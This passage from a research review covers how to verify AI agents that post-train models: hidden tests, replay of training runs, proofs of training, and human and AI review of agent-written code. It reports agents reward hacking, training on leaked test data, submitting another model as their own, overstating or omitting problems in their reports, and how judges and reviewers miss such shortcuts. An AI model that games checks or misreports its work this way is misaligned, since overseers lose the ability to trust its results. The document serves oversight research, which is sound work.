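Rules seem to help most when they forbid a specific act. In small trials with PostTrainBench, Prasad and colleagues removed the four rules that ban particular forms of cheating. Agents then cheated in four of five runs, and one model scored 99.4% on the coding benchmark. Agents didn't cheat in any of the four runs with the rules in place, although the runs differed in length and base model.

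In BaitBench, half of the runs included a rule that an improvement does not count if it depends on leaks, duplicates or overlapping sources. The rule lowered the rate of reward hacking by only 6.2 percentage points, from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, but four of the other agents showed no significant change, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by 8.3 points, which could be chance. An agent can easily recognize that it is about to train on a test file, but following the BaitBench rule is harder because the agent has to work out why its score went up.

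Asking agents to reflect did not help either. Prasad and colleagues told some agents to mark every experiment as valid, invalid or unsure, give a reason, and never keep an invalid one. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, 56.3% involved reward hacking with this instruction and 55.6% without it. The comparison was too small to rule out a modest effect.

The rule about valid improvements made some agents more candid. Among matched pairs of runs in which the agent took the shortcut both with and without the rule, it openly questioned its own method in 9.7% of runs without the rule and 26.5% of runs with it. A checker should therefore look for such doubts in an agent's report, but most reports on invalid gains won't contain any.

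A judge that reads only the final code could easily miss some reward hacking. The PostTrainBench judge read the agents' code, while the BaitBench judges also saw the agents' actions and the hidden scores. Both BaitBench judges classified 681 runs as reward hacking. In 409 of these, at least one judge found the shortcut directly in the submitted code. In the other 272, including all 41 such runs on the coin-flip task, the evidence was elsewhere, for example in how the agent had chosen its program.

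Judges also make mistakes. The two BaitBench judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, but on only 86.4% for the coin-flip task. In 23 cases where the judges agreed, a person also gave a clear verdict, which matched theirs in 18. Prasad and colleagues mostly picked difficult cases for people to label, so the judges are probably more accurate on ordinary ones. Rank and colleagues give no error rate for their judge.

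In Anthropic's experiment, limiting submissions suppressed the shortcuts only when agents were allowed about ten over hundreds of hours of work. With higher limits, the agents planned their submissions more carefully and the shortcuts came back. A limit also can't affect shortcuts that need no feedback, such as running a program to see whether it works.

Out-of-distribution tests, which use data that deliberately differs from the training data, were less reliable than one might expect. The Anthropic researchers tested the coding methods on harder problems than those used for training, but took both sets from the same collection. Methods that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also did well on the harder problems, because changing the difficulty had not removed the patterns. BaitBench's hidden sets expose the shortcuts because its researchers planted them and knew exactly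 what to remove, which is rarely possible with real data.

Wen and colleagues therefore recommend developing methods on several datasets and testing them on new ones. This is the best check on a claimed effect, provided the new data comes from a different source and the agent receives no scores on it.

A model can do well on a related test even if questions from the original test leaked into its training data. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* compared models that had seen test questions during early training with models that had not, after further training both on clean data. After supervised fine-tuning, the leak raised scores only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, it also raised scores on related tests that had not leaked. A checker who looks for a large gap between the two kinds of test could therefore miss a leak after reinforcement learning. The model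 may have become better at such questions, but its score on the leaked test would still exaggerate the improvement.

### Why hidden data says little about side effects

A hidden test can settle whether a claimed effect is real, regardless of how the agent produced the model, because the claim specifies what to test. But the test doesn't cover anything the claim doesn't mention.

In BaitBench, a program only predicts one number or label, so a test of its predictions covers nearly everything it does. A language model does many other things, so two versions could score the same on hidden function-calling requests and still give very different answers about medicine.

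PostTrainBench gives agents no reason to avoid such side effects because it scores each model only on the benchmark the agent was told to improve. A model that becomes excellent at function calling but loses its ability to write code would still score highly. Running all seven benchmarks on every submitted model and its base model would reveal the largest losses. It would still miss changes in behaviour that these benchmarks don't measure, such as flattery.

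Fine-tuning can also do less damage to PostTrainBench's base models than to a finished assistant, because the base models have not yet had the safety training that fine-tuning can weaken.

Testing the company's adapter on new function-calling requests would show whether the reported 19-point gain is real. The agent also reported that the model's other abilities had stayed the same, which this test would not check.

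## Checking the training run from its records

A hidden test measures how well a model performs, but not how the agent made it. With records of the training run, a checker can examine whether the recorded data and code, starting from the recorded checkpoint, produced the submitted weights. If they did, the agent did not submit somebody else's model, as one agent did in PostTrainBench, or train on undeclared data.

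Confirming that a training run matches its records doesn't show that the recipe is good. If the dataset contains the benchmark's answers, or innocent-looking examples that make a model misaligned, a rerun will reproduce the same bad model. But confirming the match makes other checks more useful. Auditing agents detected far more harmful fine-tunes when they could read the training examples, and reading them helps only if the model was really trained on them.

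### Replaying parts of a run

Rerunning everything takes about as much computing as the original training, so most schemes rerun a random sample:

1. The trainer commits to the data, code, settings and random seeds by publishing a hash, or short fingerprint, of each.
2. During training, the trainer saves a checkpoint every few steps and hashes it too.
3. After the last step, the trainer hands over all the hashes.
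4. The checker then picks segments at random, loads the checkpoint at the start of each one, reruns the steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The checker must not reveal its choice of segments earlier, because a dishonest trainer could then do only those segments properly. Besides the weights, the checkpoints must include the optimizer's running averages, the state of the random number generator and the position in the data, since any of these can change the next step.

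If a fraction p of the segments is false, checking n of them at random catches at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For 5% false segments and 60 checks, this is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. But a dishonest trainer may need only one false segment. In a run of 200 segments, the trainer could replace the weights during one of them and continue honestly from the new weights, so that all later segments replay correctly. Checking 60 of the 200 segments would then catch the swap only 30% of the time.

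In *ReplayAudit*, Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) tested sampled replay on LoRA training of a 7-billion-weight model. They trained it for 100 steps, saved a checkpoint every five steps and planted three faults: a false loss report, a false report of how far the weights had moved, and a skipped update. A separate program then drew ten steps at random. It accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, where the trainer had reported no weight movement but the rerun gave 0.085. The check took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. Checks aimed at the other two faults also caught them.

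A checker can try to save work by concentrating on steps where the loss or the weights changed unusually. In longer runs of the same model, the most unusual 15% of steps included 9 of 15 steps with a wrong learning rate, but only 1 of 15 skipped updates. On a smaller model, this guided sampling cut the audit time by 49% and 67% in two tests with wrong learning rates, but raised it by 38% for skipped updates. Xia and colleagues set the number of checks using their knowledge of which steps were false, which a real checker wouldn't have. The trainer also reports the losses that guide the sampling, and can try to make false steps look ordinary, so uniform sampling is safer against deliberate tampering.

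### Earlier schemes and their weaknesses

Proof-of-learning (Jia et al., 2021) already used saved checkpoints and partial reruns. The verifier reran the segments in which the weights had moved most and accepted results that were close enough to the saved checkpoints. A dishonest trainer can exploit this tolerance by making many small deviations that add up. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) notes that researchers have since demonstrated many practical attacks on the method.

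In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed a way to use checkpoints to check whether a model was trained on the data its trainer declared. A language model briefly overfits to examples it has just seen, so each checkpoint should predict the most recent declared data unusually well. This is evidence that the trainer used the declared data. It does not rule out undeclared data, as Liu and Sharma point out in *Training Witnesses* (2026), and a backdoor may need only a few extra examples.

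Some newer schemes still accept approximate matches. *SciCheck* (2026) compares the error in a rerun with the distance the weights moved during that segment. ReplayAudit and Verde require the rerun to match exactly, which leaves no tolerance to exploit but makes training slower.

### Why reruns differ

Computers round the result of nearly every calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Adding 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gives 100, because 100.4 rounds back to 100 each time. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A GPU, the type of processor that runs most AI training, splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and the order of addition can vary between GPU models or even between runs. The differences are tiny at first but carry over into every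 later step.

Deterministic kernels are versions of the basic GPU programs that always add numbers in the same order on the same machine. Getting exactly the same results on different kinds of hardware is harder, because the hardware may also round at different points in a calculation. The table shows the overhead of exact reruns for the trainer.

| Training | Where reruns match exactly | Cost |
|---|---|---|
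| ReplayAudit: LoRA, 7 billion weights | Same type of GPU and same software | 13% to 50% more time, rising with text length |
| Verde: LoRA, 8 billion weights | Different GPU models | 126% more time |
| OPEN-1B: full training, 1.6 billion weights | NVIDIA and Apple GPUs and ordinary processors | About 5 times the cost of optimized training |

In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) released the model in the last row with its data, code and checkpoints, so that anyone can rerun any step on a single consumer machine. The run had roughly 85,000 steps, so they propose that many volunteers each certify a few. They trained the model on far less data than comparable open models use, partly because of the extra cost, and it does worse than those models on benchmarks.

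Exact reruns on identical hardware are becoming routine. Xia and colleagues reran 2,100 steps on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, and every one matched exactly. *DASH* (2026) describes deterministic training as increasingly standard in industry, though the deterministic mode of a widely used attention program can lower throughput by up to 37.9%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports deterministic kernels that add minimal overhead and that its developers use for debugging. *OVIG* (2026), however, calls exact replay difficult to deploy in optimized training systems. That seems right for outside auditors with different equipment, but less so for a company that can rerun the job on the same machines.

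### Settling disagreements and certifying data

A client who doesn't have the compute to rerun even a few steps can give the same job to two trainers. If their results differ, Verde finds the mistake in two stages. The trainers first compare hashes of their checkpoints to find the earliest training step on which they disagree, rerunning only the part of the training where their records diverge. They then compare hashes within that step to find the earliest operation, such as a matrix multiplication, that gave different results. The client recomputes only that operation and rejects the trainer who got it wrong.

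If each trainer saves 20 checkpoints at every level of the search, finding the step means rerunning less than 6% of the training. The client gets the right result as long as one trainer is honest, but two trainers who collude can agree on a false one. The client also pays for the training at least twice.

Liu and Sharma have the trainer produce a certificate during the run. At every step, their software records a compressed fingerprint of the weights and a hash of the data, and it occasionally reruns a step. Given the certificate and the training data, a checker can later test whether a particular example was used. This could show whether the dataset the agent actually used contained benchmark questions. On a 2-billion-weight model, the method slowed training by a factor of at most 1.19.

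The fast version relies on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's own computer, and it assumes the trainer can't alter or imitate that program. This assumption is doubtful if the trainer is an AI agent that is good at breaking into software. The agent would be easier to control if it could submit jobs to a training machine but couldn't access the program that writes the records.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

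A zero-knowledge proof shows that a calculation was correct without revealing its private inputs. A trainer could use one to prove that certain data produced certain weights while keeping both secret. Researchers have managed this for single training steps, but the proofs take a lot of computation.

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with earlier ones, including Kaizen, a 2024 system for proving each step of a neural network's training. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended such proofs to LoRA fine-tuning. Before proving anything, the trainer makes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the hidden numbers so they cannot change later.

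| System | What it proves | Weights | Commitment | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training step | 10 million | 218 s | 882 s |
| zkLoRA | One LoRA step on one example | 3 billion | 156 s | 122 s |
| zkLoRA | One LoRA step on one example | 13 billion | 554 s | 249 s |
| zkLLMPoT | A score on 512 tokens of text | 13 billion | About 1,700 s, once per model | 131 s |

Suppose a fine-tune takes 300 steps with 32 examples each, or 9,600 examples. If zkLoRA's proving time grows in proportion to the number of examples, proving the whole run for the 13-billion-weight model would take 9,600 × 803 seconds, or about 89 days on one GPU. Xia and colleagues trained a slightly larger model deterministically at 5.5 seconds per step, so rerunning all 300 steps would take about 27 minutes. The hardware and text lengths differ, but not by enough to change the conclusion that rerunning is much faster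 than proving. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a shorter proving time of 17 to 31 seconds per LoRA step, depending on the adapter's rank, which would still add hours to a run of this length.

Liang and colleagues avoid the computation needed to prove each training step by leaving training out of the proof. The trainer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the trainer proves the model's score on it. Because the weights are already fixed, the trainer can't tune the model to the test. The proof doesn't show which data produced the model. The 131 seconds is the sum of separate timings of the main operations on artificial numbers, not the time for one complete proof.

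The company with the function-calling adapter doesn't need this secrecy, because it owns the original model and has the dataset. It can rerun the training or the test for much less.

### Which records agents leave behind

All these methods need records, and the developers of many research agents don't publish enough of them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examines 24 systems that automate parts of research, mostly in AI. Twenty were released with their code, but only nine with the random seeds or execution traces (ordered lists of what the agent did) needed to reproduce a run. The survey covers public releases, so some developers may keep better records internally.

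Ding and colleagues also recorded whether each system disclosed how it selected its results, though they warn that their coders agreed less often about this than about which files were public. Even a perfect replay of one run can't show whether the agent did many runs and kept the best. A checker therefore needs a log of every attempt, including the failures, and a selection rule that the agent fixed before seeing the scores.

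The company in the function-calling case has a script and a dataset but no seeds or intermediate checkpoints. If it reran the script, its adapter would differ somewhat from the agent's even if the agent had been honest. It could avoid comparing the two by discarding the agent's adapter and using its own. This would also remove any backdoor the agent had trained in with examples it then deleted from the submitted dataset.

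### When the loss curve looks right

An exact rerun also repeats every bug in the training code. Engineers often judge a run by its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training text and should fall over time. But the loss can fall smoothly while the model learns from the wrong tokens or part of it barely learns.

*Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to find such faults before a long run. In September and October, the system found 61 problems in the training of five recent open models with three software frameworks. Thirty-two were silent, meaning training continued without an error while the loss fell. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that had passed Plumbline's checks for stable training.

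| What went wrong | Problems (silent) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training text or the choice of tokens to learn from | 12 (11) | GLM-5.3-Flash did not learn from the token that ends a reply, so nothing taught it to stop |
| Layers under particular settings | 14 (6) | Some weights in DeepSeek-V4-Flash received eight times the correct gradient |
| Unusual text lengths | 9 (1) | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next ran out of memory at the second step |
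| Weight updates | 7 (4) | 92% of sampled weights that should have changed kept their old value |
| Resuming from a checkpoint | 5 (5) | The optimizer for GLM-5.3-Flash lost count of its steps |
| Converting a model between file formats | 10 (5) | The software swapped rows and columns in matrices of gpt-oss-20b |
| Running on several machines | 4 (0) | A run hung during its first step with every GPU busy |

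The swapped matrices in gpt-oss-20b were square, so a check of their dimensions found nothing wrong. The loss started at 17.08 instead of 1.48, but it still fell and the run passed the stability checks. An agent found the mistake by reading the conversion code.

Plumbline finds silent faults by comparing each part of training with a reference that the code under test did not produce. To test model export, for example, it trains for one step with a learning rate of zero, so the exported weights should equal the original ones exactly. To test a layer, it compares the gradient g, the direction and size of the change that training calls for, with a gradient g_ref from the model's official code:

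error = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

The layer fails the test if the error is more than four times the measured rounding noise. In runs without a known fault, the error reached 3.44 times the noise, and the faults that the test caught produced errors of at least 4.35 times the noise. The margin is narrow, so a slightly weaker fault could pass.

A coding agent runs the checks and searches for the causes of failures, but it doesn't decide what counts as a pass. Each version of Plumbline sets those rules in advance, and a comparison that the agent can't complete never counts as a pass. A second agent rebuilds every finding from the raw records, and a person confirms it. The person also approves the coding agent's plan and decides whether to make critical changes, such as a repair that would alter what a check measures.

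This arrangement guards against an agent grading its own work, but Amazon has tested it on accidental faults, not on faults an agent is trying to hide. The 61 problems also don't show how many others Plumbline missed. The layer test could not check the layers of one of the five models because no suitable reference code existed for that model.

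## Studies of people and AI reviewing AI-written changes

Reading the code exposed the swapped matrices in gpt-oss-20b, and software teams have long used the same kind of check. A programmer submits a set of code changes, called a pull request, and a colleague reads it before the team merges it into the project. AI agents now write many pull requests and review many others. Researchers have studied review records on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and have tested reviewers on changes with known faults. Nearly all of this work concerns ordinary software, where a mistake is more likely to cause a visible failure than in training code.

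### How people review agents' code

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) used AIDev, a large dataset of agents' pull requests on GitHub. In popular projects, 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests had no recorded review, and a person took part in reviewing only 16%. A comparison within the same projects does not suggest, as these figures do, that people neglect agents' code. The table shows the percentage of pull requests that received each kind of review.

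| Recorded reviewers | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| AI only | 41.0 | 34.7 |
| People and AI | 24.4 | 14.3 |
| People only | 5.7 | 16.5 |

People took part in reviewing about 30% of the agent-written pull requests and about 30% of the human-written ones. On agent-written code, 26% of their comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-written code. The remaining comments included brief approvals and thanks as well as real criticism, so a human comment is weak evidence that somebody checked the code.

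In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects, each about one block of changed code. Conversations that a person started were 11.8% longer when an agent had written the code, averaging about 1.97 comments compared with 1.76 for human-written code. The first round of human comments led directly to a related code change in 47.6% of conversations about human-written code and 17.5% of those about agents' code. Requests for an explanation made up 31% of first comments on human-written code and 17% on agents' code.

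Code authors adopted 56.5% of the specific code changes that human reviewers suggested and 16.6% of those that AI reviewers suggested. Zhong and colleagues read 383 rejected AI suggestions that had received a reply. In 28.7% of cases the suggestion was wrong, in 24.0% the code author fixed the problem another way, and in 16.4% the change was unnecessary. Because some problems were fixed another way, the adoption rate understates how often AI reviewers find real problems. The reasons for ignoring suggestions that received no reply are unknown, and more than 85% of conversations that an AI reviewer started ended after its first comment.

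### Why the studies disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from the mix of projects. In the projects where Duma and colleagues could compare agents with people, a person took part in reviewing 30% of agents' pull requests. In the other projects the share was 10% (2,454 of 23,980). The overall figure of 16% depends heavily on which projects agents work in, so it is a poor guide to how a given team handles their pull requests.

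Researchers also define human review differently. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) started with 11,048 closed pull requests from agents in the same dataset. They removed those that only bots had reviewed and described the remaining 89% as human-reviewed. Duma and colleagues required a recorded review by a person and found one for only 16% of the pull requests in their sample. The samples overlap too much for both figures to measure the same thing.

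Researchers must also decide how to count the developer who gave the agent its task. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that this developer was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests in a different collection. Agents' code gets independent review more often than human-written code if the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less often if the developer counts as the author. Either choice is defensible, because the developer did not write the code and can read it with fresh eyes, but may share the agent's misunderstanding of the task and wants the work finished.

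Findings also depend on when the data were collected. Agarwal and colleagues found that the share of merged agent pull requests without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the rate for human-written code. They contrast this with another study in which individual reviewers commented less and approved more over time. Both findings could be true if more people review agents' code but each looks less carefully.

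### What a merge or a rejection shows

Peralta and colleagues read the full history of 717 pull requests from AI agents to find out why projects had accepted or rejected them. Of 353 rejections, 35.7% followed a visible technical failure, such as a failed test. Another 31.2% had workflow causes, such as somebody else having already made the same change. The rest had no visible explanation. Rejection rates therefore exaggerate how often agents write bad code.

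Merge rates can exaggerate how often AI agents write good code. Among 364 merged pull requests, 79.1% had no feedback that led to a revision and no corrections by a reviewer. Some of those changes were probably fine as submitted, but the record doesn't show whether reviewers checked them carefully before approving them. In 15.4% of merges, the agent revised its work after feedback or a reviewer fixed it directly, so the merged code was not the agent's work alone.

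Passing the project's tests does not prove that a change is correct either. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified has agents repair real software faults and uses existing tests to judge the repairs. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, counted 14,446 passing repairs by 39 agents. Stronger tests developed by other researchers rejected 18.6% of them.

Some pull requests include new tests, which should make review easier. In *VeeReview*, Dautovi and Wu (2026) compared 1,454 agent pull requests with similar human ones from the same projects. Contrary to their expectation, agents left fewer changes without matching evidence of testing on all four of their tool's measures, by 3 to 13 percentage points.

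The tool is not accurate enough to settle the question. Dautovi and Wu required it to agree with human labels at least 80% of the time, but it agreed only 4% to 60% of the time. The human raters barely agreed with each other. A language model judged three of the measures, and a fixed rule that ignored the written description scored the fourth. After adjustment for size, linked issue reports and included tests, the difference on the fourth measure was compatible with zero. Dautovi and Wu concluded that a language-model judge responds partly to how well an author presents a change. An agent that writes tidy descriptions could therefore get credit for testing it did not do.

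### How well reviewers understand the code

GitHub records can't show what a reviewer understood. The website LeadDev surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders about their understanding of AI-generated changes and their use of AI review. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones, and 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review and benefits if companies consider human review a bottleneck, sponsored the survey.

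Yet 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Both answers can be true because manual review can be shallow. In the same survey, 58% said they understand the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 22% said their organizations track faults that reach users, so most have no direct measure of what their reviewers miss.

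*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company, conducted in July and August. Of those asked, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level matters such as design and intent. Developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests than those who didn't. AI review may still save time, since people with the most to review may be the most likely to use it.

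The shift towards reviewing design makes sense for much ordinary software, because automatic checks catch many small errors, but it is riskier for training code. A reviewer may correctly approve the plan to fine-tune on function-calling examples and miss that the script gives some of them ten times the intended weight.

### What agents leave out of their reports

Reviewers with little time are likely to depend on the agent's account of its work, which can overstate the result. Zhong and colleagues describe a conversation in which a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes into a separate pull request. The agent offered to create one, but when asked where it was, admitted that it couldn't. In 11.2% of the rejected AI suggestions the researchers sampled, a participant reported fixing the problem, but the researchers found no matching code change.

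An agent can also oversell its work by leaving out a problem. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex five research tasks based on problems that other researchers had documented. In one, samples derived from the validation data had entered the training data and raised the score. In another, the new method scored higher after getting a larger search than the baseline got. Codex did not disclose the key problem in any of the tasks. When the researchers added a tool that prompted it to review its decisions and find evidence for them, it disclosed the problem in all five.

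These cases don't show how often this happens, because the researchers chose tasks with known problems. They do suggest a remedy. A checker can ask the agent to list every change to the data, metric, random seeds and search budget, with a pointer to the relevant file or log entry, and then open those files. Asking only for an honest summary gives the checker much less to verify.

### Can AI reviewers catch plausible but wrong code?

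Shen and colleagues tested this in November with 90 agent-written repairs to Django, a widely used tool for building websites. All of the repairs had passed the original tests. Using the stronger tests and a later check of every label, the researchers classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Three Claude 5.5 models of different sizes (Opus, Sonnet and Haiku) then reviewed every repair at three effort settings, which control how much a model reasons and uses tools before it answers.

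Each reviewer received the description of the fault and the project's code with the repair applied. It could read files, run the code and write its own tests, but had no access to the official repair or the stronger tests. The researchers told each reviewer to reject a repair only if the repair failed a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered.

| Reviewer | Wrong repairs accepted, of 55 (low / medium / high effort) | Correct repairs rejected, of 35 (low / medium / high effort) | Average cost per review (low / medium / high effort) |
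|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 37 / 26 / 25 | 2 / 2 / 2 | $0.044 / $0.095 / $0.120 |
| Sonnet | 36 / 33 / 27 | 2 / 3 / 3 | $0.023 / $0.027 / $0.047 |
| Haiku | 43 / 35 / 28 | 2 / 7 / 4 | $0.002 / $0.004 / $0.008 |

More effort helped, but even at the best setting, the reviewer accepted 45% of the wrong repairs. For Opus, nearly all the improvement came between low and medium effort. At low effort it accepted 18 repairs without any recorded reasoning, and six of those were wrong. Haiku improved at high effort and still cost less than a cent per review.

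If one in six incoming repairs is wrong, about the rate for Django, then 83.3% are correct before review. Of the repairs that Opus accepts at medium effort, 90.9% are correct. That improvement is worth ten cents, but about one in eleven accepted repairs would still be wrong.

The labels are open to dispute because the stronger tests sometimes check for behaviour that the original request didn't mention. A language model judged that the request did not require the tested behaviour for 32 of the 55 wrong repairs, and clearly required it for only six. Opus at medium or high effort accepted one of those six. Among the 23 repairs left after excluding the 32, Opus at high effort accepted 8 (35%). With the 32 excluded, the benefit of extra effort was no longer statistically clear for any model. The true miss rate may be lower than 45%, but the sample is too small to say by how much.

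A reviewer's comments can be more useful than its verdict. The three models accepted wrong repairs 290 times in total. In 111 of those reviews, their comments described the fault that the stronger tests had caught but dismissed it as unimportant or outside the request. A team that reads only the verdicts would miss all 111 warnings.

### Does a second reviewer help?

Adding a second reviewer helps most when the two make different mistakes. If one reviewer misses a fraction m₁ of faults and another misses m₂, and their mistakes are independent, both miss m₁ × m₂. In general, the share that both miss is

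m₁ × (share of the first reviewer's misses that the second also misses)

The results from Shen and colleagues can be used to check whether two of the models made their mistakes independently. Opus at medium effort accepted 26 of the 55 wrong repairs, and Haiku at high effort accepted 28. If their mistakes were independent, they would have accepted about 13 of the same wrong repairs (26 × 28 / 55), but they accepted 21 of the same ones. Haiku accepted 51% of all the wrong repairs and 81% of those that Opus accepted.

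Rejecting every repair that either reviewer rejected would have caught 34 wrong repairs instead of 29, but it would also have rejected up to six correct ones, compared with two for Opus alone.

The overlap has several possible causes. Some faults are hard for any reviewer, and some of the labels are doubtful. The three models also come from the same company and probably share much of their training. The experiment included no models from other companies, so it doesn't show whether their mistakes would have overlapped less.

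Shared training can also mislead a reviewer directly. Shen and colleagues asked Opus to write the official repairs from the fault descriptions alone, and it reproduced many of them, probably because it had seen them in training. When reviewing at medium effort, Opus accepted 64% of wrong repairs where it remembered the official repair completely and 27% where it remembered only part. It may have accepted repairs because they resembled the one it remembered, but the cases it remembered completely may also have been harder to review.

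Self-review is the least independent kind of review, and it is common. AI agents reviewed agent-written code in only a few of the GitHub conversations, but 94% of those involved an agent reviewing its own work. Neither the GitHub data nor the LeadDev survey shows how many more faults self-review misses than review by another model. But a model that misunderstood the request while writing the code could easily repeat the misunderstanding while reviewing it. Earlier work cited by Shen and colleagues also found that language models tend to favour their own output when judging.

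A model that reviews its own change in a new session can't see its earlier reasoning, but it still has the habits it learned in training. If an agent inserted a fault on purpose, another copy of the same model might have the same reason to let it through. A reviewer from another company would be a better choice in both situations. A person could also write a new test directly from the request, which would add a check that doesn't depend on any model's judgement.

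### Silent departures from the request

Sometimes a change looks fine, but the code no longer does what the user asked. Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench to test whether models detect this. For one part, SilentSwap, they made five small changes to each of 100 software projects that had detailed written specifications. In one, a scoring program that should accept only exact answers now accepts answers with a similar meaning.

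The researchers confirmed that the existing tests passed before and after every change. For each change, they also wrote a new test that passed on the original code and failed on the altered version. The reviewing model received the specification and the altered project but not the new tests. It had to find and explain the departures from the specification.

Two other language models graded the explanations from 0 to 1. Average scores ranged from 0.13 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to 0.69 for Kimi K3. These scores grade explanations of the changes, so they can't be converted directly into a percentage of changes found. A tool that collected related code and the matching passages of the specification usually improved the scores. It raised Kimi K3's score to 0.73 but left GPT-5.6 Sol's at 0.60. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than those tested.

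Another part of the benchmark used 100 real sessions in which a user objected to something an agent had done. The models saw only the record up to that objection and had to identify the decision that needed the user's attention. They pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 34% to 55% of sessions, depending on the model. For three of the models, the average fell from 67% in the shortest third of the records to 42% in the longest third. An agent that trains models for hours or days can produce very long records, so a checker should ask a reviewing model about one decision at a time.

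SilentSwap is closer than most benchmarks to the problem of reviewing training code. A reward program changed from exact to approximate matching would still pass any test that uses only clearly right and clearly wrong answers. But during training, the program would reward vague answers, and the model would learn to give more of them.

### People with and without AI assistance

In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) compared social scientists who worked with and without AI. They randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams at events in 2024. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results of a published study from its data and code, look for coding errors, and propose further checks.

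Some teams used no AI, others used ChatGPT as they wished, and the AI-led teams had to leave the work to ChatGPT. People in the AI-led teams could not read the study, its data or its code themselves. An error counted as major if it could affect the study's conclusions.

| Team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
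| People assisted by ChatGPT | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| Led by ChatGPT | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

Teams assisted by ChatGPT reproduced the results about as often as teams without it, but they found fewer than half as many major errors. They found slightly more minor errors, but that difference could be due to chance. The experiment doesn't establish why the assisted teams found fewer major errors. They may have relied on ChatGPT's reading of the code, or spent time on its suggestions instead of reading the code themselves.

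The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the 37% is mainly of historical interest. AI systems have since saturated CORE-Bench, a similar test. But running the original code again repeats any mistakes in it, so people or AI systems that reproduce results at a high rate may still miss errors.

The best AI auditor reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.77 when distinguishing deliberately flawed machine-learning research code from sound code, and people with AI assistance reached 0.68. AUROC is the probability that an auditor gives a randomly chosen flawed project a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen sound one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

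Suppose an auditor gives three flawed projects scores of 9, 6 and 3, and two sound projects scores of 5 and 2. There are six ways to pair a flawed project with a sound one. The flawed project has the higher score in five of them, all except 3 against 5, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

AUROC measures how well an auditor ranks flawed projects above sound ones, but a company also has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. If the scores of flawed and sound projects follow bell curves of equal width and the alarm wrongly flags 5% of sound projects, an auditor with an AUROC of 0.77 will catch about 27% of flawed projects, and one with an AUROC of 0.68 will catch about 16%. Such an auditor can help decide which projects to examine first, but a low suspicion score is a poor reason to approve a project.

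### A wrong line in training code

Faults in ordinary software often cause a crash, a wrong page or a user complaint. A fault in training code may affect only the weights, as with the silent problems that Amazon's Plumbline system found while the loss was still falling. Correcting the code later doesn't repair the model, so the company has to train it again.

Suppose a script processes two batches of text before each weight update, and the model should learn from 100 tokens in the first batch and 10 in the second. The correct average loss is the sum over all 110 tokens divided by 110, which gives every token the same weight. A programmer might instead average each batch separately and then average the two results. This plausible-looking mistake gives each token in the long batch a weight of 1/200 and each token in the short batch a weight of 1/20.

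The script runs normally despite the mistake, and the loss can still fall. A test with two batches of equal length would also pass, because the two formulas give the same result in that case. In a dataset that mixes short function calls with long ordinary answers, the mistake could give the function calls up to ten times the intended influence. The finished model might issue commands when the user only wanted an explanation.

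A reviewer who knows about this mistake can find it in a minute by running the calculation on batches of 100 and 10 tokens and comparing the result with a sum worked out by hand. Reviewers will probably approve the code if they check only that it is readable and passes its tests. Reviewers of training code should therefore write small tests with uneven lengths, missing values and unusual settings, and calculate the expected results without using the submitted code.

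For the function-calling adapter, the company could give the agent's script to a person and to a model from a different company. Both should see the original request but not its report, so that the agent's explanations don't influence them. They might find a faulty average, a line that loads the benchmark's answers, or a scoring rule that differs from the one the company asked for.

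## Reported failures and current rules

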